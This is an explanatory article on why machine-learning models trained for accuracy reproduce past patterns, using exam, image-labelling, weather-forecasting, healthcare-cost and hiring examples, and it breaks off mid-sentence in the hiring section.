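# Status-quo bias in learned systems: why models trained for predictive accuracy tend to preserve the past

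## What it means for a trained model to preserve the past

A machine-learning model is a computer program that finds patterns in recorded examples and applies them to new cases. Banks use models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals use them to detect disease, and phones use them to suggest the next word of a message. The examples always come from the past, and the model's outputs tend to follow the patterns in them. Those patterns, including how often each outcome occurs for each kind of case, make up the past distribution. The status-quo bias of a learned system is the tendency of its outputs, or of decisions people base on them, to preserve the past distribution. "Bias" is a neutral term here, because some of what a model preserves is worth keeping.

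### Supervised learning, with last year's exam results

Many predictive models come from supervised learning, in which every training example includes a recorded answer. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a university teacher who wants to predict from a student's average grade on home assignments whether the student will pass the final exam, perhaps to decide who may sit it. Last year's records give each student's average grade, X, and whether the student passed, Y. A very simple model predicts a pass for any average grade above a threshold and a fail for any below it.

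To choose where the line goes, the teacher needs a loss, a number ℓ(Y′, Y) for how bad it is to predict Y′ when the record shows Y. The usual choice for yes-or-no questions is the zero-one loss, which counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The average loss of a prediction rule h over last year's n students is

L̂(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(X₁), Y₁) + … + ℓ(h(Xₙ), Yₙ)],

and training is a search for the rule that makes this average as small as possible. Suppose that 100 students had averages between 40 and 50, and that 30 of them passed. If the rule treats them all alike, predicting "pass" makes 70 mistakes and predicting "fail" makes 30, so training settles on "fail".

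The teacher, however, cares about this year's students. Their average loss, L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], cannot be measured yet because they have not sat the exam. To infer it from last year's loss, the teacher has to assume that last year's students and this year's are independent draws from the same fixed distribution of grades and results. If that holds, there are enough records, and the search did not cover too many candidate rules, a rule with a low loss last year will very probably have a low loss this year. Seldin states that all the statistical guarantees for this kind of learning rest on this assumption and break down without it.

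The assumption that the data a model meets in use comes from the same distribution as its training data does not always hold. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of recognising cars in photographs, where the assumption is sound for pictures from a short span of time but fails for pictures from several decades, because car models change. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) quotes the statistician David Hand's opinion that the assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". A mismatch between training data and the data a model meets in use is called distribution shift, and it comes in several types.

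The exam model carries forward the relation between grades and results, the conditional distribution P(Y|X), rather than simply repeating last year's pass rate. If this year's students have better homework grades, it predicts more passes. It goes wrong only when the relation has changed, for example because the exam got harder, and a model trained once and never updated cannot detect that change.

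### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who call machine learning conservative may mean that a model repeats the past distribution, that the model narrows or exaggerates that distribution, or that decisions based on the model keep the world as it was. The exam case shows that these are different things.

If 30% of past students in the 40–50 band passed, a model repeats the past distribution by giving each student in that band a 30% chance of passing. Whether it does so depends partly on the loss, since some losses reward accurate probabilities and others reward only the right guess, and partly on the target, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. A model trained on who passed the exam repeats a different history from one trained on who impressed the tutor. Testing then favours models that repeat the past. In a loan-approval example in *A Framework for Understanding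 Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), the builders train on 600 past cases, compare candidate models on 100 and keep 300 for the final test. All 1,000 cases come from one past, so a model that departs from its pattern will tend to score worse, even where the departure would have suited next year's applicants.

The model exaggerates the past pattern when it has to turn a 30% chance of passing into a single answer. Under the learned rule above, all 100 students in the band get "fail", so a 70 to 30 split in the records becomes 100 to 0 in the outputs. "Fail" is the answer with the fewest mistakes, so the model isn't malfunctioning. The exaggeration depends on the loss and on the decision rule, which turns a probability into an output, for instance by applying a threshold.

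Whether a model preserves the past depends mostly on how its predictions are used. If the department bars every student with a predicted "fail" from the exam, none of them will pass, including the 30 or so who otherwise would have. If it gives those students extra teaching instead, more of them may pass than last year, and the predictions will have helped to change the pattern they describe. The choice of what to predict also matters. A forecast of who will pass without help doesn't show who would gain most from help, so a department that has only the forecast may well spend its teaching hours on the wrong students.

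Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Suresh and Guttag cite research on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from large collections of text to represent the meanings of words. Embeddings from a given decade's text reflect that decade's associations between occupations and gender. This is good evidence of repetition, but it doesn't show whether anyone's career went differently as a result. *Authoritarian Recursions* (2025), a paper on AI in education, warfare and public discourse, combines several of the claims. It describes systems in which "past data defines future behavior", and a loop in which training data shapes predictions, predictions shape conduct, and conduct supplies the next training data. Such loops can occur, but each link needs its own evidence, and a loop need not preserve the old pattern. In the exam department,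 for example, predictions lead to extra teaching, and next year's records may show more passes than last year's as a result.

### Human habit, faulty data and historical bias

The phrase "status quo bias" comes from the study of human choice. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports on questionnaires that asked 486 students to make hypothetical decisions. In one version of a question, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose one of several investments. In another, much of the inheritance was already in one of those investments, and moving it cost almost nothing. Across a range of such questions, people chose an option more often when it was the existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated that in an election that would otherwise be tied, an incumbent would win by 59% to 41%.

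People show that effect when calling one option "current" changes their choice, even though the options stay the same. A trained model responds to frequencies instead, so if it learns from records of customers who change their electricity supplier every year, it will predict a change. People's status-quo bias still helps explain why predicting from the past works as well as it does. Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich for lunch every working day for 26 years, switched to chicken salad one day in 1968, and ate chicken salad from then on. A model of his lunches would have been right almost every day for a quarter of a century because of his bias, not because the model had one. After the switch, it would have been wrong every day until somebody retrained it.

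Status-quo bias also differs from the errors people usually mean when they complain of biased data. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more cases in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The fault was in the sampling, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. The other colleague predicts the suitability of job candidates from their CVs, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and his model underrates women. He also adds more examples of women, but nothing changes. The fault here is measurement bias. The ratings are a poor stand-in for actual ability, so adding more records with the same kind of rating does not help.

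A problem can remain even when the sample is complete and every record is true. The first version of the same paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), calls this problem historical bias, a mismatch between the present state of the world and the values or goals that people want a model to carry forward. Its example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women held 5% of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies, so a page of twenty results that matched this figure would show one woman. Suresh and Guttag argue that the people affected, among others, should weigh the harm and decide whether the results should match, and that the decision may go against the data even when the data perfectly reflect the world. They report that Google had recently changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

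Historical bias in this sense is status-quo bias plus a judgement that the status quo is bad. Checking the data against the world cannot reveal it, because the two agree. For example, a search engine that showed one woman in every twenty people would pass any test of accuracy against the 2018 figures. The definition also does not specify the right share. It could be half, the share of women among business graduates, or the share a firm hopes to reach in ten years, and data alone cannot settle the choice.

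### The complaint that machine learning is conservative

A well-known popular version of the complaint comes from *Instant Recall*, a 2017 essay on memory in Real Life by M.R. (then Molly) Sauter, a writer on the politics of the internet. The essay discusses predictive text, apps that resurface old posts, and the profiles that advertisers build of internet users. Sauter describes their common strategy: "Those whose past is legible will be exhorted to repeat it." The essay is most exact about predictive text. A phone keyboard draws on a general body of text and on the user's own messages, so it steers the user both towards what everybody writes and towards what this user has written before, which is narrowing as well as repetition in the terms used above.

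The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow introduced the word "conservative" when he built on Sauter's essay in a 2020 article for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. In a summary of the article, he wrote that machine learning "is fundamentally conservative, and it hates change". For example, someone who once began a message with "Hey darling" will get "darling" as a suggestion after the next "Hey", even if they are writing to end the relationship. People who have just bought a refrigerator keep seeing refrigerator advertisements across the web. After a few searches about flat-earth theories, a person's YouTube page fills with videos about them.

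These anecdotes do not all show the same thing. The keyboard is a fair example of repetition. The refrigerator looks more like bad prediction, because few people who have just bought one want another. A model that forecast purchases well, and had the sale in its data, would drop the advertisement, so greater accuracy would make that system repeat the past less. The YouTube example is a claim about how recommendations affect people's interests, and supporting it would require a study of viewers.

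Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, develops the complaint that AI is conservative into a sociological argument. "Conservative" here means maintaining the existing social, political and economic order, not supporting a party. Zajko distinguishes inaccurate output from output that is accurate but undesirable, two senses of bias that technical writing tends to mix. Better data and models can reduce inaccuracy, but they don't fix a system that accurately reproduces an unequal society, and talk of "removing bias" hides the need to decide what should replace it. Much of the argument is about institutions rather than loss functions. Zajko traces the conservatism of AI to who funds it, to close ties between researchers and industry, and to firms that benefit from the present order. If that is right, a lender or a police force could adopt a model with no statistical fault and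 still use it to do what it did before.

### When the past is worth repeating

A model should repeat a past pattern when that pattern is a law of nature or a good practice. The heart-attack model, for example, should look for the same signs of a heart attack this year as last, and a model trained on the notes of excellent doctors should keep following their practice. Zajko agrees that parts of the existing order are worth keeping or reinforcing, and objects only to conservatism as the default, because it closes off alternatives before anyone has considered them.

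The reply is correct, and how far it applies depends on telling the two kinds of pattern apart. Training cannot do this, because the loss treats both a symptom that precedes a heart attack and a rating that reflects a manager's prejudice as regularities that reduce error. People have to make the distinction, and they have sometimes made it badly.

Chasalow and Levy retell a case from the historian Dan Bouk. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit. The companies cited the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher death rates among Black Americans. The difference was real and unsurprising so soon after slavery, but the insurers argued that it would last forever, which amounted to treating the result of slavery and discrimination as a law of nature. Their opponents, who won anti-discrimination laws in several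 Northern states from 1884 on, argued that because of the Civil War, past death rates were no guide to future ones. They also argued that Black customers had a right to equal treatment whatever the rates turned out to be. Newer mortality tables could in time test the first argument, but they had no bearing on the second.

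## Choosing the loss and decision rule: what each makes a model reproduce

Last year, 30% of exam students in the 40–50 band passed. The loss and the decision rule determine whether a model outputs 30% or "fail" for students in that band. The effect of a loss is easiest to see from the output with the lowest expected loss, which a flexible enough model could learn from enough records. Real models fall short of that output, but training pushes them toward it.

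### The best output under each loss

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is a standard loss for models that output probabilities. If a model gave probability q(y) to the outcome that occurred, its loss is −log q(y). That is close to zero when q(y) is near 1, and it grows without limit as q(y) approaches 0. Suppose that, for one kind of case, each outcome y really occurs with probability p(y). Then the expected loss, summed over the possible outcomes, splits into two parts:

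−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The term −Σ p(y) log p(y) is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains even when the probabilities are known. No model can reduce it. The rest of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. Because log t ≤ t − 1, the negative of the divergence is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 0. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q(y) = p(y) for every outcome. So the model with the lowest possible log loss outputs the past conditional distribution.

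In the exam band, a forecast of 30%, last year's frequency, has an expected loss of 0.611 (using natural logarithms), all of it entropy. The loss rises to 0.693 for a forecast of 50% and 0.765 for one of 10%. Any departure from last year's frequency raises the loss, whether it comes from carelessness or from a well-founded belief that this year's teaching is better, so a model that minimizes this loss repeats last year's frequency.

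Squared error, (Y − a)², is the usual loss when the prediction a is a single number. Its expected value is Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)², so the best prediction is the mean. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, the mean is the probability, and squared error leads to the same 30% as log loss. For a quantity such as an exam mark, the mean leaves out everything else about the distribution. If half of a group scores 20 and the other half scores 80, the best prediction for each person is 50, even though nobody scored 50.

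With zero-one loss, the expected loss of answering a is 1 − p(a), so the best answer is the most likely one. That answer is "fail" whether 51% or 99% of a group failed.

A developer can also train with log loss and use a separate decision rule to choose a single answer. Suppose the department thinks that barring a student who would have passed is three times as bad as admitting one who fails. It should then admit anyone with at least a 25% chance of passing. With the same model and the same probabilities, this rule admits all 100 students in the band, while the rule that minimises mistakes would keep them all out.

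### Indistinguishable nurses and doctors

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give an example that isolates the effect of the decision rule. They imagine a dataset of photographs of female healthcare workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing visible to distinguish the two. A model with the lowest possible log loss correctly gives every photograph a two-thirds chance of "nurse" and a one-third chance of "doctor", but an image-tagging program has to attach one tag.

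The program could draw the tag at random according to those probabilities. Of 90 new photographs, 60 of nurses and 30 of doctors, it would then tag about 60 as "nurse" and 30 as "doctor", keeping the 2:1 ratio. About 40 of the nurses and 10 of the doctors would get the right tag, for an accuracy of 50/90, or 5/9. If the program always answered "nurse", it would be right 60 times out of 90, or 2/3, but it would never use the tag "doctor".

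The same holds for any set of probabilities. Drawing an answer at random according to those probabilities is correct with probability Σ p(y)². This never exceeds the largest p(y), which is the success rate of always giving the most likely answer. A developer who compares the two rules by counting correct answers will therefore choose the one that overrepresents the most likely answer, unless the rules tie.

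Random drawing preserves the proportions but mislabels individuals. In the example, it tags 20 of the 30 doctors as nurses and 20 of the 60 nurses as doctors. That may be acceptable for a photo archive whose users care about the overall picture, but no hospital should choose diagnoses at random. Where nobody needs a single answer, the program can report the two-thirds probability, which avoids both distorting the proportions and mislabeling individuals.

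Taori and Hashimoto show that if a model's learned probabilities are close to the true ones, labels drawn from them have nearly the same bias as the data. This guarantee does not cover always choosing the most likely label. It also lets them bound how much bias can build up when a model's labels enter its later training data. They cite earlier research showing that some image classifiers that fit their training labels perfectly, including the arbitrary ones, behave as if they were drawing labels at random even though they always give their top answer. A rough explanation is that such a model gives a new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph, and in this dataset two-thirds of the similar photographs are labelled "nurse". So a system that always gives its top answer does not necessarily exaggerate the bias in its data, and finding out whether it does requires counting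 its outputs.

### Why predicted averages vary less than outcomes

When the outcome is a quantity, squared error narrows the past in a different way. Write m(X) = E[Y|X] for the average outcome among cases with features X, which is the best prediction under squared error. Each outcome is this average plus a remainder, and the remainder averages zero for every X, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add up. This is the law of total variance:

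Var(Y) = Var(m(X)) + E[Var(Y|X)].

The predictions have only the variance Var(m(X)). The variation among cases that look the same to the model, E[Var(Y|X)], is missing from them.

Suppose exam marks have a standard deviation of 10, and homework averages explain 25% of their variance. The predictions then have a variance of 25, a quarter of the marks' variance of 100, so their standard deviation is 5. If both are normally distributed, 20 points above the mean is two standard deviations for the marks but four for the predictions. Among 10,000 students, about 228 (2.3%) would score at least 20 points above the mean, but the model would most likely predict no marks that high, because only about 0.003% of predictions reach that level.

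Students predicted to score 10 points above the mean do score 10 points above it on average. But when students are grouped by their actual marks, the predictions for high scorers are too low. In this example, students who scored 20 points above the mean had an average prediction of only 5 above it, and those who scored 40 above had an average prediction of 10 above. The gap doubles from 15 to 30 points, although nothing in the model stops it from predicting high marks.

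Adding random variation would restore the spread but make the predictions less accurate, as it did for the nurses and doctors. If the model drew each student's mark from the distribution for students with the same homework average, its outputs would have the full standard deviation of 10. Its expected squared error would double from 75 to 150, because the prediction and the outcome would vary independently around the same mean, so a developer who selects models by squared error would reject that version.

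### Bias amplification in image models

A model amplifies bias when its outputs are more unequal between groups than its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) gave an early demonstration, using models that label both the activity in a photograph and the people taking part. Cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men in the training photographs, and 68% more likely in the trained model's labels for new photographs. The paper's remedy leaves the trained model unchanged but constrains its predictions as a whole, so that the ratio of women to men for each activity stays close to the ratio in the training data. This reduced the amplification by 47.5% in one labelling task and by 40.5% in another. Even if the constraints removed all the amplification, the predictions would still reproduce the past imbalance in the training data.

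The cause is hard to find in photographs of real people because gender is connected with so much else in the picture. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues therefore built the bias themselves in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They used standard collections of small images, such as items of clothing or animals and vehicles, and randomly labelled half of the categories "positive" and half "negative". Then they created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, as in a photographic negative. They inverted positive images at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative ones at a rate of 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0, whether an image is inverted is unrelated to its label, and at ε = 1/2 it determines the label completely.

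With ε = 0.3, for example, 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones are inverted. If the two classes are the same size, 20% of the inverted images and 80% of the others are positive. A model that could detect only the inversion would do best under log loss by outputting those percentages as the probability that an image is positive. If it then had to choose the more likely label, it would call every inverted image negative and every other image positive, which would widen the gap between the two groups from 60 percentage points to 100.

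Real networks also receive the image's content, so the outcome depends on how much they rely on each clue. Hall and colleagues trained theirs with log loss. For each group, they compared the share given a label in the network's top predictions with the share that has it in the true labels. Their measure is zero if the gap between groups is the same in the predictions as in the true labels, positive if it is larger, and negative if it is smaller.

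Hall and colleagues found no amplification at ε = 0, where there is no bias to amplify, but consistent amplification at intermediate values. At ε = 1/2, the clothing images again showed none, since the gap cannot grow any further, while the bias shrank on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. They suspect that the network sometimes failed to detect the inversion. In a preliminary test, a network trained only to detect inversion was correct on 100% of the clothing images and 96% of the CIFAR-100 images.

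Hall and colleagues varied the network's depth from 8 to 110 layers, as well as its width and its weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. Amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity. Their explanation is that a small network has to rely on the easiest clue, which here is the inversion, while a very large one can use the inversion as an extra clue to become more confident. The weight decay that gave the best accuracy was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, and the one that gave the least amplification was 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, so tuning for accuracy alone would not have found the setting that best preserved the original proportions. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Amplification was also lower with very little data, probably because the network then failed to learn the bias at all.

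The most informative experiments changed which clue was easier to recognise. In the standard setup, amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks had picked up the inversion but could hardly recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the label was the inversion and the group was the kind of object, the bias shrank early in training instead. They also blended two photographs, one showing the label and the other the group. Bias shrank when the group's photograph was faint and grew when it was clearly the more visible.

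This fits the case of the nurses and doctors. Choosing the top answer can exaggerate a group difference only where the model's predictions are uncertain, and when its prediction is uncertain for the object but confident for the group, the model falls back on the group. Better recognition of the object therefore reduces amplification without any fairness rule. But the experiments covered only yes-or-no labels for images with two groups, so the exact pattern may not carry over to other tasks. Hall and colleagues also point out that a model with no amplification still reproduces all the inequality in its training data.

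### Record-breaking weather as a test

Record-breaking weather falls outside the past range for its place and month, so it is a hard test of whether a model trained on the past can predict something new. AI weather models learn from decades of reconstructed weather, mostly a dataset called ERA5, while the older kind of model solves the equations of atmospheric physics. A deterministic model of either kind gives one value for each place and time, while a probabilistic model gives a range of possible values, usually as an ensemble of several dozen forecasts.

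*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The paper defines records as the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each point on a global grid and each calendar month. In 2020, the weather over land broke heat records 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times, counting each grid point and time separately.

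Across all cases, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating and behave as if there were a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. They expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble because they learn from the same history. Co-author Sebastian Engelke says in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

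If that is right, the past distribution limits what these models can predict at all. But the exam marks show the same pattern without any cap. The AI models in the study minimise squared error or something close to it, so they predict roughly the average of the possible futures, which is milder than the most extreme of them. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so its peaks aren't averaged away.

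*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that evaluating only cases whose outcomes exceeded a threshold makes even a perfect mean forecast look too low. Such a forecast is the average of all the outcomes that were possible when it was made. The evaluation discards lower outcomes, so the average of those that remain must lie above the forecast. Raising the threshold never reduces the apparent error. The evaluation also ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted a heat record every day would do well in it. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

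Zhang and colleagues discuss both problems. As a check, they selected cases in which both an AI model and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES was still more accurate. The comparison also depends on which data are treated as the true weather. Their main analysis evaluated the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against the European Centre's operational analysis, its best estimate of the atmosphere when a forecast starts. HRES was also more accurate when they evaluated all the models against the operational analysis.

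Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with each reference in turn. When ERA5 both defined the heat records and served as the truth, the typical error two days ahead was 1.42 °C for GraphCast and 2.27 °C for HRES. When they kept the same records but used the operational analysis as the truth, the ranking reversed, with errors of 1.40 °C for GraphCast and 0.87 °C for HRES. The reversal also appeared in cases where both models had forecast a heat record. For observed wind records, however, HRES had the smallest errors whichever reference they used.

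Recalibrating every model's forecasts in the same way can also show whether forecasts that are too mild contain information about extremes. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) replaced each single-value forecast with a distribution fitted to the outcomes that had followed high and low forecasts from the same model. If a forecast of 33 °C often precedes 36 °C, the fitted distribution will include 36 °C. They scored these distributions over all cases, including those in which no record was broken. GraphCast did better than HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time they considered. The deterministic forecasts therefore contained information about extremes that was not apparent from their raw values.

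This measures potential performance, because the fit used the same 2020 data as the evaluation. Biegert and colleagues also report a parallel study of 2022, in which all models started from the same analysis and were evaluated against it. In that study, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer led consistently.

Probabilistic AI models allow a more direct test because they output a distribution. Researchers score forecasts of a yes-or-no event, such as a record, with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). As with the exam, the best forecast under this score is the true probability. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over every threshold, so it rewards getting the whole distribution right. Some of the new models use the CRPS as their training loss.

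In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two such systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Standard statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble cut its share of missed records to 9–16% but improved its Brier score by only 14%. The ranking was the same on measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither AI model had trained directly, but the margins were smaller. On station records, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than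 the physics-based ensemble at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four probabilistic AI models with the same ensemble, again for 2022, with ERA5 as the main reference. They scored every case using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the AI models were 18–34% better than the ensemble for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage was 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. The advantage for heat grew as the threshold moved further beyond the record, the opposite of what we would expect if the models' forecasts were capped at the training maximum.

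Wind was again the exception. In two-day forecasts of wind records, three of the four models beat the physics-based ensemble by 16–19%, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds well beyond the old record, two of those three were about 5% worse than the ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout.

A model can score better on records overall without forecasting better on the days when records fall. In the two-day heat comparison, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred and the physics-based ensemble had given too much probability to one. On the heat records that did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but someone who relies on heat warnings would also want to know how well the model forecasts the records that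 occur. For extreme cold, WeatherNext 2 also improved on the ensemble when the events occurred.

The choice of reference dataset still matters when forecasts are probabilistic. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, ERA5 and the operational analysis each contained more than 600,000 heat records for 2022, but they had only 317,268 in common. When scored against ERA5, the two AI systems no longer consistently beat the physics-based ensemble, which had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that part of the growing AI advantage on heat may come from defining records in ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the physics-based model. They also had only 28 heat cases at their most extreme threshold.

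These results suggest that the loss and the scoring method explain much of the earlier pattern of overly moderate temperature forecasts better than a hard limit set by past data does. They do not show that AI models can extrapolate without limit. Both October 2026 studies cover a single year, and the models differ in design and training period as well as in their losses. A local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere on the globe that was in the training data. The persistent errors on wind could reflect a genuine limit, and evidence on tropical cyclones and extreme rain is still thin. Wessel and colleagues recommend a sharper test, which is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model, and check whether it can still forecast them.

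## Choosing the target when the records reflect past decisions

Records about people often depend on past decisions. A hospital's accounts show the care patients received, which may be less than they needed, and a bank's files show repayments only from people the bank lent to. A model trained with a suitable loss can still carry those decisions forward, because its target may be a poor proxy for what its users care about or may be missing for everyone an earlier decision excluded.

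### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

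At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. To see how much this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

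The cause was the target, which was a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The software predicted these costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. A perfect forecast would reproduce this gap in costs, so improving the forecast would not have helped.

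Obermeyer and colleagues found that changing the target helped. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients ranked highest by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, while those ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% and 14.8%. Each model was better at predicting its own target, so the hospital could not choose a target by comparing the models' accuracy.

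The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. But a count of chronic conditions also depends on past care, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. Like the exam forecasts, it also doesn't show who would gain most from help, and hospitals assume that the sickest patients would.

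Other systems use official judgements as their targets. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares what eight deployed systems are supposed to predict with their actual targets. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is supposed to predict child maltreatment, but its target is whether a child enters foster care or is the subject of several referrals within two years. A Facebook tool for suicide risk learned from whether someone had assessed a person as high-risk.

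Wang and colleagues consider such mismatches hard to fix technically, and count them among the reasons to treat these systems as illegitimate unless developers can justify their use. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biased targets are fixable. Whether a mismatch can be fixed depends largely on what else is on record. The hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results that could replace cost, but no county has records of unreported maltreatment.

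### Outcomes recorded only for the people chosen

Even a good target may be missing for most people. An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, and a court finds out whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. Such data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker accepted. A model trained on these data learns the conditional distribution among those people, P(Y|X, accepted), but its builder usually wants P(Y|X) for everyone. The two are equal if the earlier decision depended only on the recorded features X and on chance.

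A group that was rarely chosen can stay rarely chosen. Suppose an employer has interviewed 200 applicants from group A and hired 40 of them, or 20%. It has interviewed only 10 from group B and hired one, or 10%. The true rate for group B is 25%, but with only 10 interviews, there is about a 24% chance of a result this low or lower. If the employer now interviews whoever has the highest estimated chance of being hired, it will interview only people from group A and collect no more records on group B, so the 10% estimate will never change.

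If, by luck, three of the first 10 applicants from group B had been hired, the employer would have interviewed more applicants from the group and soon learned the true rate. Choosing the highest estimate therefore corrects estimates that are too high but can leave low ones uncorrected indefinitely.

One remedy is to rank the groups by the upper limit of a confidence interval instead of by the estimate. With a common approximation, the upper limit for a rate p based on n interviews is p + 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 25.5% for group A and 28.6% for group B, so the next interview goes to group B. If the next two applicants from group B are unsuccessful, its upper limit falls to 24.0% and the employer returns to group A. Group A's limit also falls as its records accumulate, so if its hiring rate stays at 20%, the employer returns to group B after group A has had about 390 interviews in total.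 Choosing people partly to learn about them is called exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means choosing whoever looks best on current evidence.

Retraining on accepted cases alone can fail even without bad luck. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with an example that can be applied to a lender whose applicants would all repay. A tenth of the applicants have the feature x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The model gives each applicant a score of θx, where θ cannot be negative, and the lender accepts applicants who score zero or more. Training on everyone's outcomes would set θ to 0, and the lender would accept all applicants. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender accepts only the tenth with x = 1. They all repay, and retraining on their records pushes θ to the highest value allowed. The model then gives the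 other nine-tenths the lowest repayment probability it can, although none of them has defaulted.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes conditions under which selective labels can lead a model to favour the group that past decision-makers disfavoured. Suppose recruiters are prejudiced against group B and accept its members only if they are outstanding in some way that the records don't show. The few they accept will do better than group A applicants with the same recorded features, so a model trained on their outcomes will overrate group B. This effect requires prejudice in the selection, outcome data only for those selected, and information that the recruiters had but the model lacks.

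### An exploring model for job interviews

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared exploration with ordinary supervised learning on the records of a Fortune 500 company. The company received 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analytics between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters, who never met the applicants, rejected about 95% of them at the first stage. About one in ten interviews led to a hire.

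Li and colleagues trained a supervised model, a form of logistic regression, to predict whether the company hired each of the 2,617 applicants it had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They rejected two common alternatives, predicting the recruiters' choices and counting everyone without an interview as a failure, because both treat a recruiter's decision as a measure of an applicant's quality. The model then selected from the 39,947 applicants who arrived in 2018 and early 2019. After every 100 applicants, they added the new outcomes to the training data and retrained the model.

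The exploring model started with the same predictions but added a bonus for applicants unlike those in its training data D:

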